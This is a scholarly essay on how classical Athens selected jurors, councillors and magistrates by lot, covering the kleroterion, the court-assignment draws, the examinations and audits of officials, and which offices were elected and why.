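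Aristotle explains that the Athenians chose the ticket-hanger by lot because a permanent one might tamper with the results. A dishonest ticket-hanger could not improve a friend's chance by choosing a good row, since the cubes had not yet gone in. He could try to put friends side by side, but he filled only one column, so he would have needed help from the ticket-hangers of other sections. They had all just been picked by lot, so they had very little time to plan anything.

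The names were already on display in their rows when the archon poured in the cubes, so if he could have controlled the order of the colours, he could have chosen the winners, though only in groups of five. Aristotle mentions the shaking of the tickets but does not describe how anyone mixed the cubes. Pouring them all into the funnel together would have made the order hard to control, especially with the candidates watching.

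The example assumes full columns, which must have been rare. The sections were only roughly equal in size, and the number of men who came from each would have varied from day to day. Suppose that three sections have twenty men present, one has eighteen and one has sixteen. The bottom four rows then have gaps. Aristotle gives no rule for this, but two are obvious: the archon could use a cube for every row, including those with gaps, or he could stop at the last full row and send the men below it home. The table shows a man's chance of serving, calculated before the tickets go up, under each rule with five white cubes.

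| Men present in his section | Every row counts | Only full rows count |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 25% |
| 18 | 25% | 27.8% |
| 16 | 25% | 31.25% |

Counting every row gives all 94 men the same chance, but the size of the jury then depends on luck. If the white cubes fall on the short rows, the archon can get as few as 19 men instead of 25. Counting only full rows always produces 25, but men from well-attended sections then have a worse chance than men from poorly attended ones, and fourteen of them have no chance once the tickets are in place.

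The second rule seems more likely. Aristotle reports that officials set out exactly as many staves and lettered counters as they needed jurors, and they could hardly have done so if the draw might leave them several men short.

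## How were jurors assigned to courts each day?

A white cube from the kleroterion gave a man a place on a jury but did not determine which one. Further draws decided which court he sat in, which magistrate presided there, and which jurors ran the clock and counted the votes. The Athenians repeated this whole process every court day. Lanni (2026), in *Civic Engagement and the Athenian Jury*, cites Hansen's estimate that the courts sat on 175 to 225 days a year and needed 1,500 to 2,000 jurors each time.

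The jurors came from the yearly pool of 6,000, and nobody in the pool had to turn up on any particular day. Lanni believes officials drew the pool by lot, probably from volunteers, while the Center for Hellenic Studies' *Archaeological Finds Associated with the Lawcourts* treats the method as unknown.

### A juror's day

Suppose a man from Alopeke, in the tribe Antiochis, comes to the courts one morning in the 330s with the letter gamma on his ticket. Three courts of about 500 jurors each are due to sit. The thesmothetae, the six archons who managed the court calendar, have already drawn a letter for each court by lot. The letters start at lambda, the eleventh in the alphabet, because the jurors' sections use the first ten. A servant has posted each court's letter above it.

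The man goes to his own tribe's entrance and drops his ticket into the chest marked gamma. Aristotle does not explain why each tribe had a separate entrance. It may have helped to catch impostors, because a man had to come in among fellow tribesmen, some of whom would know him. State debtors were not qualified to serve, and if a court fined one for doing so, he stayed in prison until he had paid both the fine and the old debt.

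The archon draws the ticket-hangers and runs the machine, and this time the man's row gets a white cube. When the crier calls his name, he draws a lettered counter from a vase and holds it up for the archon. It is marked mu, so the archon throws the man's ticket into a chest for court mu.

According to Aristotle, this draw was meant to stop jurors from choosing their own court and to stop anyone from gathering jurors of his choice in one place. The draw would have worked well against small groups. If Antiochis supplied 150 jurors and its vase held fifty counters for each of the three courts, five friends from the same winning row would have only about a 1 per cent chance of all being assigned to the same court.

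To keep jurors from slipping into a different court, an attendant checked each man's counter again and gave him a staff in the colour painted on the lintel of his court. A man with the wrong staff would be noticed at the door. Aristotle also gives this reason for the staffs. The ticket was probably another safeguard, although he mentions only its use in paying the jurors. Public slaves carried the chests of tickets to the courts, where officials used them to call the men up by name. A juror who had sneaked into another court would have had trouble collecting his pay or getting his ticket back.

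Each juror received a token at the court door from an official picked by lot. Aristotle does not say what the token was for. The American School of Classical Studies at Athens' *The Lawcourts at Athens Sites* (1995) includes seating tokens among the finds from the courts. If the juror's token was one of these, it may have kept friends from sitting together, which would have been useful because, as Lanni describes, jurors often shouted down speakers they disliked.

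The magistrates learned where they would preside only when all the courts were full. Two thesmothetae, also chosen by lot, put cubes with the courts' colours into one box and cubes with the magistrates' names into another, and the cubes were drawn in pairs. Aristotle explains that this kept any magistrate from knowing beforehand which court he would get. The timing also made it harder to bribe jurors on the day, though he does not mention this. Each magistrate brought his own cases, so a litigant could not tell which jurors would judge his case until this draw, when they were already inside the court.

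The presiding magistrate then draws one ticket from each tribe's chest and picks five of the ten. One of these jurors runs the water clock and the other four count the votes. Our man is one of fifty jurors from Antiochis in this court, so he has a 1 in 100 chance of getting one of these jobs. Aristotle says that the draw prevented anyone from tampering with the clock or the count in advance. The clock limited the speeches, and in most cases the juror in charge stopped the water while the clerk read out a law or an affidavit. If he stopped it late, he could have taken speaking time from one side.

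The other five men whose tickets came out of the chests organise the pay. They learn the order in which the jurors will be paid and where each tribe should gather. The stated purpose of this arrangement is to avoid a crush.

A public case takes all day. When the speeches are over, each juror gets two bronze ballots, one with a hollow stem for the prosecutor and one with a solid stem for the defendant. Officials hand them out in front of both sides so that nobody gets two of the same kind. The juror drops the ballot that counts into a bronze urn and the other into a wooden one. The lid of the bronze urn lets in only one ballot at a time.

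Each juror kept his fingers over the ends of his ballots' stems to hide his choice from the litigants. This probably also discouraged bribery, since a man who had paid for a vote could not check that he had got it. Fifth-century jurors had a single ballot and two urns, one for conviction and one for acquittal, which presumably made it easier to see how a man voted.

The juror gives up his staff and, as he votes, receives a bronze token marked with the numeral 3 because it is worth three obols. Aristotle explains that this made sure everybody voted, since a man who did not vote got no token. A tie counts as an acquittal. If the jury also has to fix damages, the jurors hand back their tokens, take back their staves and vote again. The man from Alopeke collects his three obols after all the voting is finished. That is at most a third of a day's wage, which by Lanni's figures was between nine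 and fifteen obols at this time.

### How the procedure developed

Fifth-century jury selection was much simpler, but historians give different accounts of it. In Lanni's account, jurors lined up at a court and officials let them in until the benches were full. Carawan (2015), in *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, argues that jurors belonged to one court for an extended period. His evidence is the chorus of Aristophanes' *Wasps*, a group of old comrades from neighbouring places who go to court together. Both accounts could be right, since a man attached to one court might still have had to queue for a seat. Lanni cites a passage from the same play in which jurors worry about being turned away.

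If the same jurors regularly sat in the same court, a briber could find out who they were and approach them before the trial. If seats went to the first men in line, he could have sent his friends early to take them.

Aristotle reports that Anytus, a general tried for losing Pylos, an Athenian fort in the Peloponnese, in about 409 BC, escaped by bribing the jury and was the first person to do so. He tells the story just after explaining that Pericles introduced jury pay to compete with the generosity of his wealthy rival Cimon. Some critics complained that the pay had made juries worse, because ordinary people were always keener to serve than men of better position.

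The story is weak evidence against jury pay. Pericles had introduced jury pay decades before the trial, and Aristotle does not show that the jurors took Anytus's money because they were poor, or explain how Anytus reached enough of them to win. The story also comes from the historical part of the treatise, which is less reliable, and enemies of an acquitted general had reason to allege bribery. The story does show that later Athenians thought a whole jury could be bought. Historians often connect this fear with the later reforms, but Aristotle never says that the case changed how jurors were selected.

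According to Carawan's reconstruction, Athens assigned jurors in two stages by the late 390s. Once a year, officials used kleroteria in local centres to decide who would serve, and gave each chosen man a section letter that depended on his deme. Then, on each court day, a simple draw in the Agora matched the letters with courts. A litigant could no longer be sure which section would hear his case, but the men in a section still served together.

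Two jokes in Aristophanes' *Wealth*, from 388, fit this system well. In one, a slave tells an old man that his letter has been drawn for the court of the coffin, and that Charon, the ferryman of the dead, is handing out the tickets. In the other, the slave says that frequent jurors are eager to be listed under many letters.

The second joke suggests a fraud. If the courts needed three of the ten sections on a given day, an honest man with one letter had a 30 per cent chance of serving, while a man with three letters had about 71 per cent. In *Praxagora’s Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, Carawan suggests that some jurors also used spare letters to get into cases where bribes were on offer. He thinks jurors could still obtain or forge extra tickets after the city introduced bronze ones in about 378.

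Carawan's evidence for the location of the machines is weaker. In Aristophanes' *Congresswomen*, from the late 390s, the heroine Praxagora takes over the government and promises to put the kleroteria in the Agora and use them to assign everyone to dinner in the former courts. Carawan infers that the machines were then in regional centres. The line implies that they were not already in the Agora, but they could just as well have been at the courts.

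Carawan dates the real move to drawing jurors individually to about 370 BC, from two fragments of the comic poet Eubulus. One lists kleroteria among the things for sale in the Agora. The other is a riddle about an upright figure, bored through from head to foot, that gives birth to men one by one. Some of them receive a livelihood and the rest wander off. The figure is recognisably an allotment machine with its tube, which suggests that jurors were now being drawn as individuals. Carawan also concludes from "one by one" that each machine handled the men of a single trittys, the group of demes that a tribe had in one region. The riddle is weak evidence for this, since the phrase would equally suit a crier calling out names.

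The new daily draw would have made spare letters less useful, because a man now had to present his ticket among his own tribe and wait for his row to be selected. By the time of Aristotle's treatise, the separate draw of counters also split up men from the same section.

Historians, including Dow, have usually assumed that jurors got their section letters at random. Carawan (2016), in *Court reform, klērōtēria, and comic testimony*, argues instead that the letters originally followed demes or regions, to give each part of Attica an equal opportunity to serve. He cites a speech of 348 in which a man called Mantitheos assumes that he and a half-brother with the same name and deme would have identical tickets. But Carawan himself says those were not jury tickets, so he has to assume that officials assigned both kinds in the same way.

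Carawan's scheme would also have made little difference to the late juries. He suggests that any row of five tickets would have included men from all three of a tribe's regions. If letters were assigned at random and the regions were equally represented, about 62 per cent of rows would have included all three anyway. A tribe that supplied 150 jurors used thirty rows, so its jurors would nearly always have been well mixed under either system. His theory is more plausible for the 390s, when whole sections served together.

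### Was the procedure partly a ritual?

The late procedure seems to have had more draws than it needed. Carawan remarks that the successive layers look redundant, and Dow was puzzled that the Athenians used machines with five columns when ten would have been faster. Bers (2000), in *Just rituals*, calls the procedure a "rigmarole" and suggests that it also worked as ritual. Carawan accepts that its symbolism mattered but also looks for a practical explanation.

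There is a good case for the ritual reading, because jurors held up their counters, answered to their names and carried coloured staves into court in front of other citizens. Lanni points out that jurors received no crowns or other public honours, and thinks many came for the satisfaction of judging rich and powerful men. A formal entrance with a staff would have added to that satisfaction. It would also have shown the litigants that nobody had picked the jury.

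Aristotle's explanations support the practical reading. In these chapters he gives about ten reasons for particular steps. Most concern cheating, one concerns crowding, and none concerns religion or the dignity of the court. This is not decisive, because he was describing the rules rather than making them, and a ceremony can affect people even if nobody designed it to. But he wrote while the courts still worked this way, and he evidently expected his readers to find these reasons convincing.

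Some of the apparent redundancy also makes sense as protection against dishonest officials. An archon who palmed counters could have put his friends in the same court, but he could not have chosen which case they heard, because the magistrates' draw came later. If someone rigged the magistrates' draw, the case would still have gone to a jury that the earlier draws had mixed. The draw that gave each court its letter is harder to justify, because it changed nobody's chances of sitting in a particular court as long as the counters were well shaken. Habit or a liking for ceremony may explain it better.

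If Carawan has reconstructed the history of the courts correctly, it also supports the practical reading. Each change made a known abuse harder, first the bribing of familiar groups and then the use of extra letters. A wish for ceremony would not explain the order of the changes.

Still, Lang (1994), in *Life, Death and Litigation in the Athenian Agora*, goes too far in claiming that the lot, large juries and the random assignment of cases "precluded bribery or corruption". Drawing lots to assign jurors to courts was least useful against bribery in the most important trials. Aristotle says that three courts combined for these to form a jury of 1,500, which on Hansen's estimate was most or all of the jurors needed on a normal day. Anyone selected by the kleroterion would then probably have heard the big case, whatever counter he drew. Lanni allows that some men may have turned up in the hope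 of sitting on a famous trial. If officials also held the later draws on those days, which Aristotle does not say, the draws would have been largely ceremonial.

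## How were the Council and the magistrates drawn, and what kept them in check?

The Athenians drew jurors every court day, but they drew the Council and the magistrates only once a year. A man chosen for one of these posts usually served the full year and often handled public money, so the city examined him before he took office, watched him during his term and audited him at the end.

### The draw for the Council

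Each deme filled its own seats on the Council from its own candidates, who were probably volunteers. The number of seats roughly followed the size of the deme, from 22 for Acharnae, the largest, to one for some small demes. A man's chance of serving therefore depended on how many men in his deme stood for its seats. If twelve men in Halimous stood for its three places, each had a 25 per cent chance, however many candidates there were elsewhere in the tribe.

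No ancient writer describes this draw step by step. Thucydides mentions councillors chosen "by the bean", so officials probably drew black and white beans before they had a machine. Demont's version of the kleroterion, with one column for each tribe, would suit a board of ten better than the Council, because selecting names in rows of ten would ignore how many seats each deme was due. A separate draw for each deme's seats seems more likely, with or without the machine.

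Officials also drew substitutes by lot, who stepped in if a man died or failed his examination. The orator Aeschines claimed that his enemy Demosthenes had bought his seat on the Council of 347/6 without being drawn as either a councillor or a substitute. The accusation may well be false, but Aeschines could hardly have put it that way unless his audience knew that substitutes existed.

The Athenians also drew lots for the order in which the tribes presided over the Council. According to Aristotle, the first four tribes served for 36 days each and the other six for 35. The president changed every day, so 35 or 36 of each tribe's fifty councillors held the post during the year, or about seven in ten.

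During his night and day in office, the president kept the public seal and the keys of the sanctuaries that held the city's treasure and records. He and a third of his colleagues, whom he picked, had to stay in the Tholos, the round building where the presiding fifty ate.

He did not chair the meetings. Whenever the Council or the Assembly met, he drew nine men by lot, one from each of the other tribes, and then drew one of the nine as chairman. The nine took over the agenda, kept order and judged the result of each vote, so the tribe that had prepared the business had no control over the voting. A man could be chairman only once a year, and the draw left very little time to bribe him.

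### How many citizens served on the Council?

The limit of two terms in a lifetime allows an estimate of how widely Athenians shared the work. The city needed between 250 new councillors a year, if everyone served twice, and 500, if no one did. Hansen argues from the daily presidents that the real number was about 400.

In a stable population, dividing the number of new councillors each year by the number of citizens who reached thirty each year gives the share of those citizens who sat on the Council at some point in their lives. Hansen's survival rates imply that about 550 men reached thirty each year in a population of 21,000 adult male citizens, if deaths were spread evenly between eighteen and forty, and about 810 in a population of 31,000.

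| New councillors a year | With 21,000 citizens | With 31,000 citizens |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (everyone serves twice) | 45% | 31% |
| 400 (Hansen's estimate) | 73% | 49% |
| 500 (nobody serves twice) | 91% | 62% |

Even on the lowest figure, almost a third of the men who reached thirty served on the Council. The share was higher among men who lived into middle age, because most councillors served in their forties and many men their age had died by then. Assuming the larger population and Hansen's figure of 400, about 60 per cent of the men who lived to forty would have served.

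Equality by Lot's *Athens as a democratic precedent* (2017) uses the rotation rules to argue that relying on volunteers did not narrow the pool of office-holders much. This argument is convincing if Athens had only 21,000 citizens. If it had 31,000, half of the men who reached thirty could have avoided the Council all their lives, and the half who served may have been richer or more interested in politics than the rest.

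### The boards of magistrates

Some boards did not follow the usual pattern of ten men, one from each tribe. The Forty, who judged small lawsuits, had four men from each tribe, and there were only five road commissioners. The ten commissioners who ran the games at the Panathenaea, the great festival of Athena, served for four years because that was the interval between the main celebrations.

A man could hold each civil office only once and could not hold two offices in the same year, but a former market inspector could still enter the draw for the prison board. Hansen (1980), in *Seven Hundred Archai in Classical Athens*, allows that a small group of active citizens may have put their names forward every second year and held many posts between them. The term limit was therefore much weaker for the magistracies than for the Council. It prevented anyone from building a career in one office,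 but a determined man could still spend much of his life in public service. Taylor (2007), in *From the Whole Citizen Body?*, finds, however, that the lot spread offices widely across Attica, while elections favoured the demes near the city.

Boards of ten also limited the damage one bad draw could do. Suppose a fifth of the candidates were unfit. If the city drew a single official, it would get an unfit one in one year out of five on average. A board of ten would have a majority of unfit men less than 1 per cent of the time. Boards gave less protection against theft, since one dishonest treasurer might be enough. On the same assumption, 89 per cent of boards would include at least one unfit man.

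The boards often divided their work. Five of the ten City Commissioners, for example, looked after Athens and the other five the port of Piraeus. Hansen thinks most magistracies were part-time, since many of the men who supervised sanctuaries or festivals had only a few days' work a month. Pritchard (2014), in *The Public Payment of Magistrates in Fourth-Century Athens*, estimates that more than a third were full-time. He counts among these the City Commissioners, who had to make the dung-collectors dump their loads well outside the walls and see that slaves removed the bodies of people who had died in the street. The two views are compatible, because by Pritchard's estimate a man could still combine most posts with earning a living.

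### Were there 350 magistrates or 700?

Historians have disputed Aristotle's figure of 700 magistrates at home in the fifth century. The papyrus also gives 700 for those abroad, but editors reject that number because a scribe probably repeated the first. The historian A. H. M. Jones also rejected the figure for magistrates at home. He counted the offices in the second half of the treatise, treated the list as nearly complete, and put the number at about 350 in the later fourth century.

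Hansen set out to show that a figure of 700 magistrates was about right for both centuries. Following a law that Aeschines paraphrases, he defined magistrates as men over thirty whom the city chose by lot or vote to serve for more than thirty days, examined before they took office and audited afterwards. That definition leaves out priests, envoys, heralds, arbitrators and paid clerks. The 500 councillors also counted as magistrates, but he kept them separate from the 700.

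Hansen then counted between 322 and 329 magistrates in the treatise. Inscriptions and speeches add at least 90 whom it omits, and probably nearer 129, for a total of between 412 and 458. Among them are the ten curators of the dockyards, who looked after the warships and collected debts from the men who had commanded them. Hansen also estimated that the many state sanctuaries in Attica required another 100 to 200 religious officials, though no surviving source mentions them.

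The first two steps are strong evidence against Jones. His estimate left room for only about 25 missing magistrates, and Hansen found several times that number. The third step is much less secure, and even if one accepts it, the total is between 512 and 658. Hansen's conclusion that there may well have been 600 to 700 therefore depends on other boards that nobody has identified.

He has a reasonable argument for expecting some. Historians long treated the clerk for laws and the clerk for decrees as one man, until a newly found inscription listed them separately. Scholars could not confidently identify the board that ran the mint until a dedication was published in 1963.

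The evidence shows that Athens had more than 400 magistrates and makes 700 possible. Pritchard notes that other historians have widely accepted Hansen's figure of 700, but his claim that Hansen has put it beyond doubt is too strong. Some magistrates were elected, so the number chosen by lot was lower than the total.

Even the lower total meant a lot of work for a small citizen body. Hansen's 700 magistrates and the 500 councillors together made up about 8 per cent of citizens over thirty in any one year. He was still assuming 21,000 citizens; with 31,000, the share would be a little over 5 per cent.

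### When the demes sold offices

The Athenians once distributed some magistracies among the demes, as they did the seats on the Council. Aristotle reports that the demes began selling them. The city responded by drawing these magistrates from the whole tribe, leaving only the councillors and the guards of the dockyards to the demes. He gives no date for the change and does not explain how the sales worked.

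One way to buy an office would have been to get the other candidates to withdraw before the draw. If a deme had one place on a board and five men wanted it, the buyer only had to persuade four others. They could have agreed to this at a deme meeting and put his money into the deme's common fund. In a draw from the whole tribe, the same man might have faced fifty rivals from a dozen demes, some of them a day's walk away, and he would have had no hope of buying them all off.

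The reform therefore increased the number of candidates in each draw without changing the method of drawing. It also removed the guarantee that each deme would have a turn. This may be why the Athenians did not extend it to the Council, even though Council seats were open to the same abuse. One of the main purposes of the Council's structure was to spread its members across Attica, and a draw from the whole tribe might have left a small deme without a seat for years. But Aristotle does not give a reason, and it is harder to explain why the dockyard guards were still drawn by deme.

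### The examination before office

Every magistrate, whether drawn or elected, had to pass an examination called the dokimasia before taking office. The outgoing Council examined the next year's councillors and the nine archons, and the archons then faced a second examination in court. Other magistrates were examined only in court. The Council's decision had once been final, but by the time of the treatise a man it rejected could appeal to a jury.

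Aristotle records the questions for the archons. The examiner asked a candidate who his father, mother and grandfathers were, and which demes the men belonged to. He then asked whether the candidate had a family tomb and shrines of Apollo and Zeus, and where they were. He also asked whether the candidate treated his parents well, paid his taxes and had served on the campaigns he was called up for. The candidate had to produce witnesses to all this. Then the examiner asked whether anyone wished to accuse him.

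A vote followed even if nobody came forward to accuse the candidate. A single man used to cast it as a formality, but the Athenians later made all the jurors vote, so that they could still reject a dishonest candidate who had got rid of his accusers.

Most examinations must have been short. Even at five minutes each, the Council would have needed more than forty hours to examine the 500 incoming councillors. Hansen notes that nobody asked the archons their age, even though they had to be over thirty. He suggests that officials could easily check it in the military register, which grouped citizens by year.

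In a well-documented case from 382 BC, Leodamas won the draw for the chief archonship but failed his examination. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* preserves what is probably part of his defence. His accuser, Thrasybulus, claimed that an inscription on the Acropolis had once named Leodamas as a public enemy, and that Leodamas had erased his own name under the Thirty, the oligarchs who ruled Athens in 404/3. Leodamas answered that the Thirty would have trusted him more if he had left it there.

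The examiners were not persuaded, and the post passed to his substitute, Evander. The speechwriter Lysias then wrote a speech for an opponent who wanted the Council to reject Evander too. The speaker attacks Evander's conduct under the Thirty and argues that the lawgiver had designed the examination largely to deal with men who had held office under an oligarchy. Evander appears in the list of archons for that year, so this time the objection failed.

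Crochetière similarly thinks the examination was aimed at the threat from oligarchs. The speeches support her, but most of them come from the decades after the Thirty fell. An amnesty protected most Athenians from prosecution for what they had done under that regime, and the examination was one of the few occasions when an enemy could still bring it up. The questions Aristotle lists two generations later mainly establish that the candidate was a genuine Athenian who had met his obligations to his family and the city, and none of them mentions oligarchy.

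The examination therefore tested status in every case and loyalty when an accuser raised it, but it hardly tested competence. Nobody asked a future treasurer whether he could keep accounts, or a future archon whether he knew the law. Military service and tax payments were some evidence of a man's reliability, but they would not have reassured critics who objected that public office needs expertise.

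Magistrates who lacked experience could get help. The three senior archons each chose two assessors. One archon chose his father. Theogenes, a king archon, chose a man named Stephanus but later dismissed him on the advice of the Areopagus. Many boards also had clerks, some of them paid men who moved from one board to the next. Aeschines began his career this way. A board of beginners could rely on a clerk who had done the work before, but this also gave him a good deal of influence.

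### Checks during the year

Once the archons had passed, they stood on a stone where the pieces of a sacrificed animal lay and swore to govern justly and according to the laws, and to dedicate a golden statue if they accepted gifts because of their office. They repeated the oath on the Acropolis and then began work.

Ten times a year, the Assembly voted on whether the magistrates were doing their jobs properly. A general who lost this vote went before a court, which could punish or reinstate him. Allotted magistrates faced the vote too. A speech from about 340 BC, preserved under Demosthenes' name, mentions a year when the Assembly suspended all six thesmothetae. One of them had been taking advice from his brother Theocrines, who had a bad reputation. The board got its crowns of office back only after begging the people and promising that Theocrines would stay away. The speaker was prosecuting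 Theocrines and had a strong motive to exaggerate, but the event was public and many of his listeners would have remembered it.

This vote was the nearest thing to a regular test of performance. Citizens could have used it against a lazy or incapable magistrate as well as a corrupt one. But several hundred officials came up for approval at a meeting that also had to discuss the grain supply and the defence of the country, so citizens can only have looked closely at officials whom somebody accused.

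The Council supervised the money more closely. It drew ten auditors from its own members to check the magistrates' accounts in each tenth of the year. Officials also handled much of the money in front of the whole Council. The ten Receivers-General divided the payments due to the city among the boards of officials on the same day they collected them. The next day they brought in a list of the amounts on a wooden tablet, read it out and asked whether anyone knew of any wrongdoing. If someone made an accusation, the Council voted on it at once.

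Any citizen could also report a magistrate to the Council for failing to obey the laws. If the Council found against the magistrate, he could appeal to a court. Aristotle connects the limits on the Council's power with the case of Lysimachus, whom it had sentenced to death without a trial. Lysimachus was already with the executioner when Eumelides of Alopeke intervened, arguing that only a court could put a citizen to death. A jury acquitted Lysimachus, and the people took away the Council's power to impose such punishments on its own authority.

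The Athenians also held the Council to account for its work. A Council that failed to have the year's new warships built lost the reward normally given to a retiring Council. The Council used to choose the plans for public buildings and award the contract for Athena's robe, but the Athenians gave these decisions to a jury chosen by lot because they thought the Council had shown favouritism.

### The audit and the courts

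At the end of his term, each magistrate had to go through the euthynai, a two-stage audit. He first submitted his accounts to a board of ten auditors, who were separate from the Council's committee and had ten assistants. The auditors announced the results before a jury of 501, with the magistrate present. If they had found something wrong, the jury could try him straight away.

An official convicted at his audit of embezzlement or taking bribes had to pay ten times the amount involved. The fine for stealing 100 drachmas was therefore 1,000, or 400 days' wages for a labourer who earned fifteen obols a day. For a third offence, which Kenyon translates as "unfair dealing", he paid only the sum that the jury assessed, although this doubled if he did not pay by the ninth of the year's ten periods. This offence may have covered losses through carelessness as well as minor misconduct. If so, it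 was the part of the audit that came closest to punishing incompetence.

The second stage dealt with complaints about conduct that would not appear in the accounts. The Council drew one examiner from each tribe, with two assessors to help him. During market hours the examiners sat by the statues of the heroes after whom the tribes were named. For three days after a magistrate had passed his audit in court, anyone could bring a complaint against him. The accuser wrote his own name and the magistrate's on a whitened tablet, with the offence and the penalty he thought suitable. If the examiner considered the charge proved, he passed a private complaint to the judges for that tribe and a public one to the thesmothetae, who could bring it before a jury.

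Prosecutions often depended on personal enemies who could afford training in public speaking. Pritchard points out that at the audit, however, the ten assistants acted as public prosecutors. The auditors could therefore pursue a poor and obscure magistrate whom no rich man had reason to attack, and the speeches mention convictions of such men. Anyone who could not pay his fine became a public debtor and lost his civic rights.

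Pritchard concludes that fear of these penalties, together with shame, kept the great majority of magistrates honest. Hansen thinks that they commonly accepted gifts and held on to public money for a while, and that the people tolerated this within limits. Pritchard has the better evidence on public attitudes, since jurors punished even small bribes and short delays in returning funds. But the convictions show only what happened to men who were caught, and no surviving record gives the number of magistrates who passed their audits or who stole and got away with it.

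## Which offices were elected, and why?

Elected officials went through the same examination and audit as the men chosen by lot, but the Assembly had voted for them and could re-elect the military officers among them every year.

Aristotle begins with three exceptions to the use of the lot in routine administration: the military treasurer, the superintendent of springs, and the commissioners of the theoric fund, which gave citizens money to attend festivals. The Athenians elected these officials and all their military officers. Aristotle mentions a few more elected officials in later chapters.

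| Elected post | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Generals (strategoi) | 10 | Commanded the army and fleet and defended Attica |
| Taxiarchs | 10 | Led the infantry of their own tribes |
| Hipparchs | 2, and 1 for the island of Lemnos | Commanded the cavalry |
| Phylarchs | 10 | Led the cavalry of their own tribes |
| Treasurers of the state ships *Paralus* and *Ammonias* | 2 | Managed the ships' money |
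| Commissioners of Enrolment | 10 | Drew up the list of cavalrymen |
| Military treasurer | 1 | Managed the war fund |
| Commissioners of the theoric fund | Not stated | Managed the festival fund |
| Superintendent of springs | 1 | Looked after the water supply |
| Superintendents of the Mysteries | 4 | Helped the king archon run the Mysteries, a secret cult of Demeter |
| Master shipbuilders | Not stated | Built the warships |
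| Reading clerk | 1 | Read documents aloud to the Council and the Assembly |

The Assembly also elected envoys, as Taylor notes, but they served for a single mission and held no yearly office.

### The finance posts

Athens elected some of the officials who handled its money and chose others by lot. Demont puts the most important financial posts among the elected ones, which is true of a few powerful posts in the fourth century. But Athens used the lot to choose the treasurers of Athena, who took charge of the goddess's gold and the temple's money. It chose the Receivers-General, the auditors and the Commissioners for Public Contracts, who leased out the silver mines and sold the right to collect taxes, in the same way.

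Elected and allotted officials often worked together. According to Aristotle, the allotted Commissioners for Public Contracts granted leases jointly with the elected military treasurer and theoric commissioners. The Council watched and voted on who got each lease, so the elected officials could not award a mine to a friend on their own.

The theoric commissioners became powerful in the middle of the fourth century. In 355 Athens lost a war against its allies and was short of money. The politician Eubulus restored its finances, largely through the theoric fund, which received surplus revenue. The orator Aeschines said in a speech of 330 that, because the people trusted Eubulus, the commissioners had taken over the work of the Receivers-General and the road commissioners, run the dockyards and built a naval arsenal. By his account they managed almost the whole city.

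Aeschines had a reason to exaggerate the importance of the theoric commissioners, since this helped his case. He was arguing that an ally's proposal to crown Demosthenes was illegal because Demosthenes was a theoric commissioner at the time and had not yet passed his audit. But many of the jurors would have remembered Eubulus, so Aeschines can't have invented the claim entirely.

A law proposed by Hegemon later reduced the commissioners' powers, but its terms are lost. Aristotle describes the Receivers-General and the road commissioners as separate boards, chosen by lot and doing their own work, as one would expect if Hegemon's law had returned that work to them.

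The next dominant figure, Lycurgus, managed the city's revenue for about twelve years in the 330s and 320s. Aristotle does not mention his post. According to an ancient biography preserved among Plutarch's works, the law barred anyone elected to manage public money from serving more than five years, so Lycurgus had a friend take the title while he kept control. The Athenians evidently wanted able financiers but worried about how much power they could gain.

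It is unclear how long the elected treasurers normally served. Aristotle says they held office from one Panathenaea to the next, but Athens celebrated a small Panathenaea every year and a great one every four years, so he could mean a term of one year or four. No source establishes how the Athenians of the fifth century chose the treasurers who received the tribute of their empire.

### How the Assembly chose generals

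The Assembly held the military elections after the sixth of the year's ten periods, as soon as the omens were favourable. The earliest possible date was therefore the 215th day of the year. If the new generals took over at the start of the next year, they waited up to 140 days. The Council had to discuss the election before citizens voted by a show of hands.

Little else about the procedure is certain. Taylor points out that historians have filled the gaps from Plato's *Laws*, which describes an imaginary city. She thinks candidates or their friends probably campaigned beforehand, and cites Alcibiades, who advertised his Olympic victories. No ancient writer explains how far a man's money or family swayed the voters, but her comparison of election and selection by lot shows that elections favoured men from demes near the city.

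Each tribe originally supplied one general. By the time of Aristotle's treatise, the Assembly chose all ten from the citizens as a whole. He does not explain the change, but under the old rule the two best commanders in Athens could not both serve if they belonged to the same tribe. One taxiarch still came from each tribe, presumably because he led his own tribesmen.

Five of the generals had fixed jobs. One led the infantry abroad, one defended Attica, and two guarded the port of Piraeus. Another organised the rich citizens who paid for the warships. The other five went wherever the city needed them. The Assembly assigned these jobs by vote, whereas public arbitrators drew lots for their cases.

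Generals could serve any number of times. Pericles won election fifteen times, and Plutarch credits the fourth-century general Phocion with forty-five terms. Thucydides wrote that Athens under Pericles was a democracy in name but was in practice ruled by one exceptional man.

Generals, including Pericles, faced the same ten votes a year in the Assembly as other magistrates, and the thesmothetae brought the generals' accounts before a jury. In 430, during the war with Sparta, the Athenians turned against Pericles and fined him, though they soon elected him again. An Oxford University Press blog article on sortition (2016) cites him as proof that even the greatest elected leader had to answer to his fellow citizens.

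A general had no special right to decide policy. He had to persuade the Assembly like anyone else, and Taylor notes that many generals of the fifth and early fourth centuries were also leading speakers there. Some historians think the roles of general and speaker separated after the 370s. Taylor considers the change less sharp than they suggest, but it would help explain why the finance posts were important. A politician who was not a soldier, such as Eubulus, could build a career on managing the city's revenue.

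### Why these posts?

The usual explanation is that the elected offices required skill. In the *Politics*, which Demont quotes, Aristotle says that democracies draw lots for all offices, or for "all but those which require experience and skill". This explanation fits the shipbuilders and the superintendent of springs well. In 333 the Athenians honoured one superintendent, Pytheas of Alopeke, for building a new fountain, repairing another and looking after its underground pipes, work that a man picked at random could easily have done badly.

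That explanation fits the generals too, but voters had a broad idea of what made a good one. In Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, a collection of conversations with Socrates, a veteran called Nicomachides complains that he has lost an election despite his many wounds, and that the winner, Antisthenes, knows only how to make money. Socrates replies that Antisthenes has also won every contest in which he paid for a chorus, though he knows nothing about music, because he finds the best experts and pays them properly. Socrates suggests he might do the same in war. Xenophon may have invented the conversation, but it would have had little point for Athenian readers if voters always preferred the most experienced soldier.

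The need for skill does not explain every case. The auditors had to find mistakes and thefts in the accounts of several hundred officials, yet the Athenians chose them by lot. The Athenians had once elected the clerk who kept the Assembly's resolutions, and Aristotle reports that distinguished and trustworthy men used to win the post. Later they chose him by lot too, although he still had charge of all the public documents.

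The Old Oligarch, a writer hostile to the democracy, offers a different explanation in the pamphlet translated by E. S. Marchant as *Constitution of the Athenians, wrongly attributed to Xenophon*. He argues that some offices, such as the generalships and cavalry commands, bring safety to the whole people when managed well and danger when managed badly. He says the poor do not ask for a share in these offices by lot, because they see that they gain more by leaving them to the most influential men. They want the offices that pay a salary.

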